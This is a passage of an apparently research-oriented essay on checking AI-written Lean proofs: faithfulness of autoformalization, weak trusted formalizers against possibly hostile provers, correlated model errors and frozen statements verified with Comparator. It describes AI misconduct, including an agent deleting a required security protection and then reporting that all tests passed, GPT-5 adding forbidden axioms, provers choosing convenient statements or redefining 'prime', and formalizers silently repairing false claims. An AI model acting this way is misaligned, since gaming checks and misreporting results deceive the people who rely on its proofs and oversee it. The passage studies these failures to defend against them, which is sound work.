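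Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule, accepting a translation only if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a sample of 59 translations by Harmonic's prover Aristotle, the rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 cases. The reviewers considered 44 of the 46 accepted translations faithful. These high scores partly reflect how few of Aristotle's translations were wrong. Only six compiled but were unfaithful, and the rule caught four of them. It did better on the GPT-5.2 system, where it caught about 90% of such hidden errors, judging by human audits. The reviewers disagreed with one another in 9 to 24% of cases, depending on the pair, so no judge could have matched them all.

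Another method translates the Lean statement back into English and compares the result with the original question. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) measures their similarity using sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, and uses that score as a reward for training a small formalizer. The model that translates back should not see the original question, or it could repeat it. Even then, its translation may hide a mistake. In the earlier example, Lean rounds 1/4 down to 0, so `11^(1/4)` means 11⁰, but the model may translate it as "the fourth root of 11".

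A program called BEq can also test equivalence inside Lean by trying to prove each of two formal statements from the other. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare expert-confirmed translations with other accepted translations of the same claims. BEq proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent, including 67 that were written differently. The other 70 remained undecided, because a failed proof search does not show that two statements differ. The method also needs a correct formal statement to compare with, and an asker who had one would not need a formalizer.

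Mohammad and Sheikh try to do without that reference. From the English claim, a language model generates related claims that should follow from it, or that it should follow from. After translating these into Lean, a program tests whether the formal statement has the expected connections. For the extreme value theorem, one such claim could be that a particular continuous function on a closed interval has a highest point. They set each method to reject about 3% of faithful statements by mistake and compared how many of the unfaithful ones it caught:

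| Method | All errors | Errors about types |
|---|---|---|
| Translating back into English | 59% | 40% |
| Asking a language model | 63% | 42% |
| Testing related claims | 90% | 66% |

Type errors, such as confusing natural with real numbers, were the hardest for all three methods. The 90% is probably optimistic for real use, because fixed rules had produced the errors and the related claims were designed to expose exactly those kinds. On translations with natural errors, the method still agreed with experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the method can fail because a model also has to translate the related claims, and it can make the same mistake there.

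Tests of equivalence also have a logical problem, because if B is a theorem, then "A implies B" is a theorem whatever A is. Any two theorems are equivalent in this sense, including Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4. A strong prover can therefore prove the implication by proving B from scratch, without using A. The tests are informative only if they restrict the proof, for instance by allowing only simple proof methods or, as in the BEq comparison, by requiring that the proof of one statement use the other.

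### How much accuracy a weaker model loses

Zhang and colleagues had models of very different strength translate the same 227 textbook statements. The table gives the percentage of statements that each kind of model translated acceptably, and the percentage where the translation compiled but reviewers found a real error. People reviewed the translations from the GPT-5.2 system with tools, and two newer models reviewed the others.

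| Formalizer | Accepted as faithful | Compiled but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained to prove theorems | 5–6% | 7–14% |
| Small models trained to formalize | 10–14% | 5–20% |
| General models from 2025, one try | 20–27% | 0.4–3% |
| GPT-5.2 with compiler and search tools | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one try | 83% | 0.4–1.3% |

The last column matters most for safety. With one try, GPT-5.2 usually fails visibly, so it rarely misleads anyone but leaves most questions untranslated. Tools make it useful, but then 27% of its compiling translations are wrong. The figure for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is about 1%, not counting any errors the judge missed. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training, since the textbooks' sources are public.

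Older general models did better in these results than small models trained to formalize, which suggests they are the better choice for a trusted formalizer. GPT-5.2's accuracy did not measurably improve when it could get a first draft from Herald, one of the small formalizers. General models also ranked ahead of a specialized prover on the Pólya and Szegő problems. But general models vary a lot. Porto gave the same five statements to four of them, and they translated 5, 3, 0 and 0 successfully.

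Alternatively, the strong model can write the statement and the trusted model can just judge it. This avoids the weak model's translation errors, but an older model has trouble judging newer models' translations. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but reviewers found real errors in only 4 of them. Many of the others were unusual but correct ways of writing the claim. In nine pairs of translations, GPT-5.2 graded the two differently, but a Lean proof showed that they were equivalent.

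When errors are rare, most rejections can be false alarms, even if the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are unfaithful, it rejects 270 unfaithful and 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 unfaithful and 99 faithful ones, so 8% of its rejections are correct. People who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the judge. A hostile model could also keep drafting statements that suit it until the judge accepted one.

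### Helpful corrections

A trusted formalizer can produce a convenient statement because it is trying to help. For example, *LeanSide*, the system that checks students' proofs, mistranslated incorrect steps far more often than correct ones.

In 12 cases, the formalizer had silently repaired a small mistake to make the step compile. For example, a student might leave out a transpose and multiply two matrices whose dimensions do not match. The formalizer adds the transpose, a separate prover proves the corrected step, and the student sees a green mark next to the wrong step.

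LeanSide shows students an English version of each Lean statement, written by a model that has not seen their proof. By comparing this version with what they had written, the students recognized 83% of the unfaithful steps, although none knew enough Lean to write even a simple proof. In 11 of the revisions, a student found a mistake because the system had corrected it. The students who overlooked a change had usually seen a green mark and moved on to the steps with errors. An asker could make the same comparison before the prover starts, when there is no green mark to distract her.

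In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured silent repair on a larger scale. They collected 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model make a small change to each, intended to make it false. Eight formalizers translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If the translation of a false version was provable, the formalizer had repaired the error.

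One step involved a real number x with 3ˣ = 5. A small formalizer called Kimina treated x as real in the correct version, but declared it a natural number when a changed number made the step false. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement of the false step was vacuous and the prover could prove it.

All four small formalizers in the study often repaired false steps. Goedel, the best at translating correct steps, also made the most repairs on the three harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suspect the repairs are a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean. The four larger general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, made far fewer repairs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) found a similar problem in models that translate whole proofs. Most of the seven models it tested did not faithfully carry over a changed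 value, symbol or step.

These results weaken the case for trusting a model because it is small. A small formalizer may be unable to plan a deception but still have a trained habit of writing provable statements. If the company's program leaks records in a special mode for support staff, such a model might add the assumption that this mode is off, because the claim that the program doesn't leak records would otherwise be false. The prover would then certify the leaky program without anyone having intended harm.

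Sometimes the asker wants the formalizer to repair the question. Someone who writes Fermat's Last Theorem without the word "positive" will be glad if the formalizer adds it, as long as it reports the change. Before relying on a formalizer, the company could run Cornish and colleagues' test on its own questions, including some that are deliberately false, and count how many of the formalized versions can be proved.

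### When the weaker model is the better choice

A weaker, trusted model makes more mistakes when writing the formal statement than the untrusted prover would, but the prover may choose a convenient statement if it writes its own. Invented numbers can illustrate how to weigh these two risks.

Suppose the weak formalizer mistranslates 40% of questions, and the prover can prove a quarter of the mistranslations. The asker then receives a wrong certificate, meaning a valid proof of an unfaithful statement, for 10% of questions. A strong prover that formalizes its own questions mistranslates only 5% by accident. If a quarter of those are provable, accidents produce wrong certificates for 1.25% of questions. But there are also questions, say 30%, for which it cannot prove the faithful statement. Let s be the chance that it produces a convenient statement and proves it on one of these. Its wrong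 certificates then come to

1.25% + 30% × s.

This equals 10% when s is 8.75/30, or about 0.29. The self-formalizing prover gives fewer wrong certificates below that value, and the weak formalizer gives fewer above it.

The value of s depends heavily on the setup. In the logic experiments by Kim and colleagues, s was about 0.06 when GPT-5 worked in one pass and 0.43 when it worked in two stages. These figures are estimated from its definite answers to problems whose correct answer was "uncertain", though some of those cases are due to faulty or ambiguous problems. Repeated attempts also raise s. With a 5% chance per independent try, s passes 0.29 on the seventh.

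The break-even point also depends on the other numbers. A lower break-even point favors the weak formalizer, because the prover is then the worse option even if it chooses convenient statements less often.

| Change to the example | Break-even s |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.29 |
| The weak formalizer mistranslates 10% of questions | 0.04 |
| The prover can prove half of all mistranslations | 0.58 |
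| The prover cannot prove the faithful statement for 60% of questions | 0.15 |
| A check catches 35% of accidental mistranslations | 0.19 |
| A check catches 90% of accidental mistranslations | 0.03 |

The 35% comes from FaithSieve, whose check caught 7 of 20 unfaithful statements, and the 90% is Mohammad and Sheikh's best result. The last two rows assume that the check never catches a convenient statement, since the prover could keep drafting until one passed. On that assumption, a good automatic check helps much more when the weak model writes the statement than when the prover does.

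A stronger prover has the opposite effect if it has no preference about the answer. It can prove more of the weak formalizer's mistranslations, and it needs a convenient statement on fewer questions. If it can prove half of all mistranslations and fails on only 15% of faithful statements, the break-even value is above 1, so the weak formalizer is worse even if the prover picks a convenient statement whenever it is stuck. The trusted formalizer therefore has to improve along with the prover. This may happen without much effort, because today's new model will be the older, better-tested one in a year or two. By then it may translate almost as well as the newest prover.

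The calculation counts wrong certificates per question, but an asker who holds a certificate wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. With the weak formalizer, 60% of statements are faithful and the prover can prove 70% of those, so 42% of questions get a correct certificate and 10% a wrong one. About a fifth of certificates are therefore wrong. The self-formalizing prover gives correct certificates for up to 66.5% of questions, so it can give more wrong ones before its certificates become less reliable than the weak formalizer's. The break-even value by this measure is about 0.49.

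In real data, proved statements were more often unfaithful when the problems were harder. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements and two small provers tried to prove them. On MATH-500, a set of mostly moderate problems, 6 to 10% of the proved statements were detectably unfaithful. On three years of the harder AIME contest, 25 to 88% were. Statements that were both proved and detectably unfaithful made up about 3 to 4% of all statements on MATH-500 and 3 to 15% on the AIME, so the invented figure of 10% is plausible. A separate formalizer, even a fairly strong one, does not protect an asker whose questions are mostly too hard for the prover.

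All these numbers are averages, and a hostile prover would use convenient statements selectively. It could keep its average low by answering most questions faithfully and save the convenient statements for the few answers that matter to its goals. It might even use one where it could have proved the faithful statement. The weak formalizer's mistakes, like a person's, do not depend on the prover's goals. If the company's program leaks and the prover is trying to hide the leak, the chance of a wrong certificate in the example is 10% with the weak formalizer. That chance rises to nearly 100% if the prover writes the statement itself and can keep trying.

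## How independent one model is of another

The comparison between a weak formalizer and a hostile prover assumed that the formalizer's mistakes are unrelated to the prover's goal. That assumption is fair for an engineer but less safe when the formalizer is another language model, because the two models may share training text, come from the same company, or even be copies of each other.

### Shared misreading and coordination

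Suppose the company asks the prover to write the program as well as prove it correct. The prover takes "show" to mean "display on the screen", so its program sends whole records to the browser and hides them on the page. If the formalizer reads "show" the same way, its specification covers only what appears on the screen, and the proof succeeds. The error comes from a shared misreading, not from anyone's intent. A formalizer that read the word more strictly would have prevented it, because the proof would have failed and somebody would have looked for the reason. A prover that supplies only a proof can also share the formalizer's misreading, and then it won't warn the asker that the statement doesn't match the question, as it otherwise might have.

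Coordination means that the formalizer writes a statement because it suits the prover. The two models can do this without exchanging messages. If two copies of a model both aim to make the company believe that its program is safe, they will probably settle on the same convenient reading of the question. Christiano's critics had the same worry about his genies. Researchers have measured shared mistakes in several ways, but the case for guarding against coordination rests mostly on argument.

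Shared misreadings can be common even if neither model influences the other. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why with a formula from the theory of software reliability. Let b(x) and t(x) be the chances that two models go wrong on question x. If their errors are independent once the question is fixed, the chance that both go wrong on a random question is

E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

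The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same questions are hard for both models. Suppose 10% of the company's requirements contain an ambiguous word, and each model misreads half of those and no others. Each model then misreads 5% of the requirements. Both misread the same requirement in one case in 40 (10% × ½ × ½), which is ten times the one in 400 that multiplying 5% by 5% would give.

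Ghanem therefore treats independence as a measurable property of a pair of models. A version of his test for this setting would compare the formalizer's rate of misreading on requirements that the prover misreads with its rate on all requirements. In the example those rates are 50% and 5%, a ratio of ten, whereas independent models would have a ratio of one.

### Five conditions

Independence is easier to judge as five separate conditions. The formalizer should be a different author from the prover, not see the prover's attempts, gain nothing when a proof succeeds, have a different origin from the prover, and finish before the proof begins.

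A different author means a separate run of a model, with its own instructions, that the prover cannot start, steer or stop. This keeps the prover from rewriting the statement. A fresh copy of the prover can qualify, but only if someone else launches it. If the prover launches the copy and writes its instructions, it can dictate the statement.

Keeping the prover's attempts from the formalizer prevents it from fitting the statement to them, since a failed proof often reveals which extra assumption would have helped. A company can unknowingly undermine this separation by sending the question back with a bare "try again" whenever the prover fails. The formalizer still sees no attempts, but the process selects statements by whether they can be proved, and each further draft adds to the risk of a wrong certificate. A fresh copy of the prover is also a hard case, because it can try the proof itself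 or recognize which version would be easier for it to prove.

A reward for successful proofs can teach a formalizer to write convenient statements out of habit. The formalizer must therefore be free of that reward in training as well as in use, which rules out an older version of the prover if its developers had already rewarded it for finished proofs. The company can also introduce the reward by accident if it tries several formalizers and keeps the one whose statements get proved most often. This selects for convenient statements even if nobody trained the models to write them.

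Origin covers a model's weights and training data. Two models with different origins are less likely to have learned the same misreading or acquired the same aim in training. According to Ghanem, two models might share training text, a common ancestor or teacher, a training procedure, and the tools and instructions around them. A model from another company usually has different weights and a different training procedure, but it was trained on much of the same text.

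If the formalizer finishes before the proof begins, nobody can change the statement to help a proof that is failing. It is also easy to confirm that the formalizer saw no attempts at the proof, since none existed yet. But it may have seen attempts at earlier questions. A formalizer that has worked alongside the same prover for a year, with access to the records, may be able to predict quite well what that prover can prove.

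| Condition | Fresh copy of the prover | Older version of the prover | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different author | Only as a separate run | Yes | Yes |
| No sight of attempts | If withheld, but it can guess them | If withheld | If withheld |
| No reward from proofs | No, because training rewarded them | Depends on its training | Depends on its training |
| Different origin | No | Partly | Different weights, similar text |
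| Finished first | If the asker arranges it | If the asker arranges it | If the asker arranges it |

Withholding the attempts, removing the reward and finishing the statement first all make it harder to fit the statement to the prover. But they don't correct a misreading that both models learned from the same text, or stop a fresh copy of the prover that shares its hostile aim, since that copy can write a convenient statement on its first draft. The asker can guard against such a copy by using a formalizer with a different origin, or one too weak to work out which statement would suit the prover.

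### An engineering standard for independence

Engineers have long separated the people who check a system from those who build it. IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineering body IEEE (2025), covers how to check that a system meets its requirements and suits its users. It was first published in 1986, and the current edition dates from August 2025. It distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Roughly, the checkers should not have worked on the design, the developer's managers should not decide what they check, and the developer should not control their budget. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, call independence the most misunderstood feature of this kind of checking and describe it as freedom to work without interference.

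In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) adapt the three kinds of independence to AI agents. Technical independence applies to both the conversation and the model, so the checker must be a different author, must not have seen the attempts, and must have a different origin. Managerial independence means that the builder's software does not start, configure or stop the checker. Financial independence becomes independence of incentive, because a checker that earns a reward whenever the builder passes has the same incentive as the builder. They also require the checker to settle its first set of tests before it sees the program.

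Ghanem argues that the standard's three kinds of independence no longer guarantee that checkers will make different mistakes. Two firms with separate staff, managers and budgets would satisfy the standard, but if they licensed the same model, they would make the same mistakes. Different origin therefore needs to be a separate condition when the checkers are models.

### What a fresh copy can catch

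Sion and April also tested a fresh copy of the builder's model, using software tests in place of formal statements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and its own tests for them. A fresh copy of Claude then wrote tests from the specification alone, and added more after reading the program. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of 46 faults planted in reference versions of the services. The fresh copy's tests from the specification alone caught 90.6%, and its full set caught 95.4%. The builder had usually handled the relevant cases correctly in its program but had not tested them. One such fault tied a repeated payment request to the login session instead of the user. The fresh copy also had far more computing effort available for writing tests, which may explain part of its advantage.

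When GPT-5.5 replaced the copy, it caught 85.1%, no more than the builder. This doesn't show that origin is unimportant, because GPT-5.5 may have been worse at writing these tests. More importantly, the builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the code contained no misreading for a model of different origin to catch.

The fresh copy also helped expose ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left five points in one specification unclear. Working from that specification alone, the copy produced questions about two of them in most runs, while the builder produced questions about none of them. A formalizer that reports such questions lets the asker settle an ambiguous word before two models misread it. It will still miss some ambiguities, since no model produced a question about whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which the specification left open.

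*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) shows how much a system can achieve by separating information without using a second model. The system looks for coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description. Such tasks are dangerous because a coding agent may do whatever it takes to pass the tests. In one case, an agent deleted a security protection that the description required it to keep, then reported that all tests passed.

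SpecGuard uses three agents. One reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean specification of what the program should do. Another translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them. A third connects the two, and Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both. If none could, the system returns a proof of the conflict. Biyani and Dvijotham hide the tests from the first agent because somebody may have corrupted them, and a specification based on corrupted tests would contain the same error. A formalizer that reads a prover's failed attempts runs a similar risk.

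The researchers tested SpecGuard on 349 tasks from real Python projects, after altering the tests to contradict the task descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Sol as all three agents, it detected 57% of the conflicts and proved 51.1%. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1% of cases and was undecided in the rest. Claude Fable 5 had the highest detection rate, 72.8%. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge that could read both the description and the tests missed 39.8% of the conflicts. But on unaltered tasks, SpecGuard raised more false alarms than the judge, 6.0% against 2.3%.

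The lower miss rate cannot be credited entirely to hiding the tests, because SpecGuard also writes a formal specification and often declines to answer, whereas the judge always gave a verdict. Most of SpecGuard's specifications were good. A manual audit of 60 formalizations behind successful proofs found 52 faithful, 2 too weak and 6 spurious. On a separate set of 187 programming exercises, Lean proved 180 of its specifications equivalent to human-written ones.

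One model could fill all three roles because the error came from somebody changing the tests, which could not affect an agent that had not seen them. But if the agent had misread the description because of its training, a second copy of the model would probably have misread it too.

### Separately written programs that fail together

The classic evidence on shared mistakes comes from human programmers. In the experiment reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote the same program from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the project with each other. The program decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. On a million random tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed.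 But the programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some tests eight failed at once.

Knight and Leveson suggested that people have trouble with the same hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Some supporters of combining separately written programs objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment's finding matters here because a program and a formal specification are both precise versions of an English text. Knight and Leveson also mention an earlier project in which one person wrote the specifications in three specification languages. They considered those versions independent in syntax only, and the same would be true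 of a model's Lean statement and its own restatement of it in Dafny.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 23 models. The agents produced 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial screening. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Using a different agent system helped little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those from different systems (87 of 158) failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 65% of those from the same system (34 of 52).

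Most of the failing programs made the same mistake. The programs were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many checked the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Among the programs in each language, exactly 419 tests made at least two fail, which suggests that this mistake caused nearly all of the 429 joint failures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models from different companies can share a mistake, but weak evidence about how often they do.

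*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) makes up for some of this with a broader study of twelve models on 224 problems. On ordinary tests, about 66% of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Formal statements often fail on edge cases too, as when a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem wrongly allows zero.

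Programs from the same model had the most similar failures, and prompting the model to reason step by step or to try something unconventional made almost no difference. New instructions are therefore unlikely to make a fresh copy of the prover interpret the question as a different model would.

### Stronger models and similar mistakes

Models also seem to make more similar mistakes as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) grouped 130 models by ability and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. Stronger models made more similar errors, even after the study corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose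 the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate pairs agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Coming from different companies is therefore weak evidence that two models have separate origins.

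Almost any model is prone to certain wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered questions about Colombian law wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by checking how often other models give the same wrong answer to each question. As its title indicates, differences in how models were made still help predict which ones fail together.

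Humans appear to differ more from one another than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports how strongly models' errors correlate when they judge which of two answers is better. The average correlation between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56. Across all six frontier models tested, pairs from different companies averaged 0.42, while three Google models averaged 0.40 among themselves. The correlation between a frontier model and a much weaker one was only 0.07.

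A weak formalizer may look almost independent of a strong prover on these figures, but the asker cares how often both are wrong. If their error rates are a and b and the correlation is ρ, that happens with probability

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The frontier models were wrong about 11% of the time and the weaker ones about 34%. Two frontier models from different companies would then both be wrong on about 5.3% of questions, and a frontier model and a weaker one on about 4.8%. The weaker model's errors are much less related to the frontier model's, but it makes so many more of them that the overlap is nearly as large. The comparison is probably more favorable to the weaker model when the models are formalizers, because they can mistranslate a question in different ways, while two judges choosing between two answers always agree when both are wrong.

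These studies may overstate how alike strong models' mistakes are, because when the answer key is wrong, two strong models can both be marked wrong for giving the right answer. Nogueira and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in code, where stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. None of these results directly settles how independent an older version of the prover would be. Its lower ability should make its mistakes less like the prover's, but their common ancestry should make the mistakes more alike.

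Similarity is also a problem when a model only approves statements. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. If the prover drafts a specification about what appears on the screen, a similar model may approve it because it interprets the word "show" the same way. This unintended agreement would look like coordination to the company.

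A company can measure shared misreadings before it chooses a formalizer. It could have the prover and each candidate formalize the same questions, check their statements against faithful ones written by experts, and count how often each candidate makes the same mistake as the prover. The test is much less informative about coordination, because models that coordinate have a reason to do so only on questions whose answers matter to them.

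## Fixing the statement before the proof, and changing it afterwards

Whoever writes the formal statement, the asker has to make sure that the prover proves exactly that statement. The statement and every definition it relies on should therefore be frozen, which means that someone fixes them before the prover starts and the prover cannot edit them. A program has to enforce this rule, because the prover may not obey an instruction to leave the statement alone. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5 sometimes added axioms although its instructions forbade it.

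### A trusted file and an untrusted one

For Lean, that program is Comparator. The Lean Language Reference calls it the "gold standard" for proofs that may be malicious. The formalizer writes a challenge file with the definitions and the theorem, and puts `sorry` where the proof should go. The prover returns a separate solution file, which repeats the theorem and adds a proof. A settings file names the theorem and lists the axioms that the proof may use, normally just the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

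According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, the check then has four main steps:

1. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and exports the results in a simple format.
2. It collects every definition behind the challenge theorem, including the definitions behind those definitions, and checks that the solution uses the same ones.
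3. It checks that the proof relies only on the permitted axioms.
4. It runs the solution through Lean's kernel, and through a second, independently written kernel if the user wants one.

The sandbox is needed because a Lean file can contain code that runs during compilation, and a hostile prover could use such code to rewrite the challenge file. For the same reason, the asker must not compile the prover's file on her machine before she runs Comparator. She must also trust the libraries that the challenge file imports.

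Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator, explained its design in a discussion that Rute (2025) started, titled *FRO's new verifier*. The user trusts the challenge file completely and assumes that the solution file may be "arbitrarily evil". Rute had suggested that a program could extract the challenge file from an AI's finished proof. Böving thought this was an easy trap to fall into, because the statement would then come from the untrusted AI again.

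Comparator's second step closes the gap that let LongCat-Flash-Prover cheat in training, but such a thorough comparison takes time. Böving needed about 20 seconds to check one recent proof, and he guessed that training would need each check to take about a second or less. Rute fears that developers will use weaker checks in training and unknowingly reward models for exploiting the weaknesses.

In December 2025, Rute (2025) described Comparator as at best a beta version in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, but a year later it comes with Lean. An older tool, SafeVerify, makes a similar comparison. According to Reservoir, SafeVerify's users include the leaderboard of PutnamBench, a set of competition problems.

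### A prover that redefines "prime"

Suppose the asker wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes. Her challenge file contains a definition and a theorem:

```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  2 ≤ n ∧ ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n

theorem large_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, N < p ∧ IsPrime p := sorry
```

In words, a number is prime if it is at least 2 and has no divisors except 1 and itself, and for every number N there is a prime larger than N. The prover returns this:

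```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := 2 ≤ n

theorem large_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, N < p ∧ IsPrime p :=
  fun N => ⟨N + 2, by omega, by unfold IsPrime; omega⟩
```

The theorem's text is identical in both files. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because N + 2 is larger than N and is at least 2. Someone who compared only the two theorems would not notice any difference. Comparator also checks the definition of `IsPrime`, and it rejects the solution because the two files define it differently.

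Other tricks fail too. If the prover keeps the right definition but declares the theorem as an axiom, the solution fails the axiom check. If it gives its own definition a new name, the theorem no longer matches. Changing what a symbol such as `∣` means, which Rute lists among the known exploits, also fails because Comparator compares the definitions behind the symbols.

The prover can still add whatever definitions it needs for the proof. For example, Euclid's argument might use the product of all numbers up to N. That product does not appear in the theorem, so nobody has to read or agree with its definition.

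### What freezing cannot fix

Philipp (2026) warns in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, "A wrong specification can be frozen." Suppose the asker writes that *some* divisor of n is 1 or n, when she means every divisor. Since 1 divides every number, each number from 2 upward now counts as prime, and N + 2 works again. Both files contain the same wrong definition, so Comparator accepts the proof.

A frozen statement may also leave something out. In Philipp's project, AI agents build programs that check the answers of automated solvers. The frozen specification for one of these programs requires every answer it accepts to be right. A program could satisfy this and still reject correct answers on some hidden signal, or secretly copy its input elsewhere. Philipp thinks only a review of the specification can close this gap.

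Sometimes the formalizer cannot write the whole statement because part of it is the answer. Comparator therefore allows blank definitions for the prover to fill in, which means that the prover is again writing part of the statement. Suppose the prover must define `Answer` and prove that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when `Answer` does. The asker hopes for "true" or "false", but the prover can define `Answer` as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove in one step that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. According to the tool's documentation, every solution that fills in a definition needs an additional check, possibly by a person.

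For a yes-or-no question, the asker can avoid leaving a blank in the statement by fixing both the statement and its negation beforehand and accepting a proof of either. When the answer is a number, she can look at the number the prover proposes, write it into a copy of the challenge file, and run the comparison on that copy.

A company that asks the prover for a program as well as a proof also leaves part of the formal statement for the prover to fill in. If the frozen specification requires only that no customer sees another's records, a program that shows nothing to anyone will satisfy it. The specification also has to include what each customer must be able to see.

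### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

When Levent Alpöge released his proof on November 20, the statement he needed was already in Mathlib. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces it. The zeta function assigns a complex number to each complex number s, and the statement is that every s where the function is zero has real part one half, apart from the long-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes s = 1, because the function has no natural value there but Lean requires Mathlib to give it one. The statement avoids two traps that caught other formalizers. Because n can be 0, the formula for the known zeros uses n + 1, so the list starts at −2. And the real part of s is a real number, so Lean reads `1 / 2` as a half instead of rounding it down to 0.

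Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published on Xena a list of four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria, starting from the statement that experts had already vetted. The volunteers' file with this statement imports only Mathlib, so none of Alpöge's own code could affect what the statement means. Two programs, Comparator and con-leche, compared the statement with his theorem and both found an exact match, which left only the proof for the checkers to verify.

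Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, documented much of this on the day of the release. His challenge file contained the Riemann hypothesis and four other theorems, including a version for the wider family of Dirichlet L-functions. He also compared all 8,322 compiled files in the Mathlib copy being used, byte for byte, with the official ones. Without that check, an altered Mathlib with a different zeta function could have gone unnoticed. By the evening, con-leche had matched all five theorems. Comparator had passed the statements and axioms in one run and was still checking the proof.

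To check the proof, Sutherland ran Lean's kernel on each of the library's 175,187 modules. An independent kernel called nanoda checked the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in just over three. The proof used only the three standard axioms. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he began it in the summer, when people were finding bugs in Lean's checkers and worried that AI agents might exploit them. He has not yet seen an agent try this unprompted.

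Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so similar models helped both to find the proof and to check it. This would be a concern if anyone had to trust the agent's report of the result, but other people could repeat the checks, and dozens compiled the library and got the same exported proof.

Few formal statements are as easy to check as that of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis means, so nobody had to ask what its author meant. The formal statement takes two lines on top of Mathlib, while that of the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000. People without a stake in Alpöge's proof had written the statement, and Mathlib's contributors had tested its definitions by using the same theory to prove an older theorem about primes.

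The problem's fame also attracted volunteers with powerful computers. Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory to repeat the check. Buzzard ran out of memory when he first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

The company with the customer records can follow the same steps, but it has none of these advantages. Only its own staff know what `shown` should mean, and nobody has tested the definition by proving other theorems with it.

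### A leaderboard and a software project

Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses frozen statements on a larger scale. According to Lean's page for the leaderboard, new problems go through careful review, while Comparator judges the solutions automatically. The organizer used Aristotle and two other AI tools to prepare many of the problems, so the trusted statements depend on that review. To keep the benchmark hard, the organizer usually drops any problem that Aristotle solves in a single query. This probably also removes some statements that are easy only because they contain a mistake.

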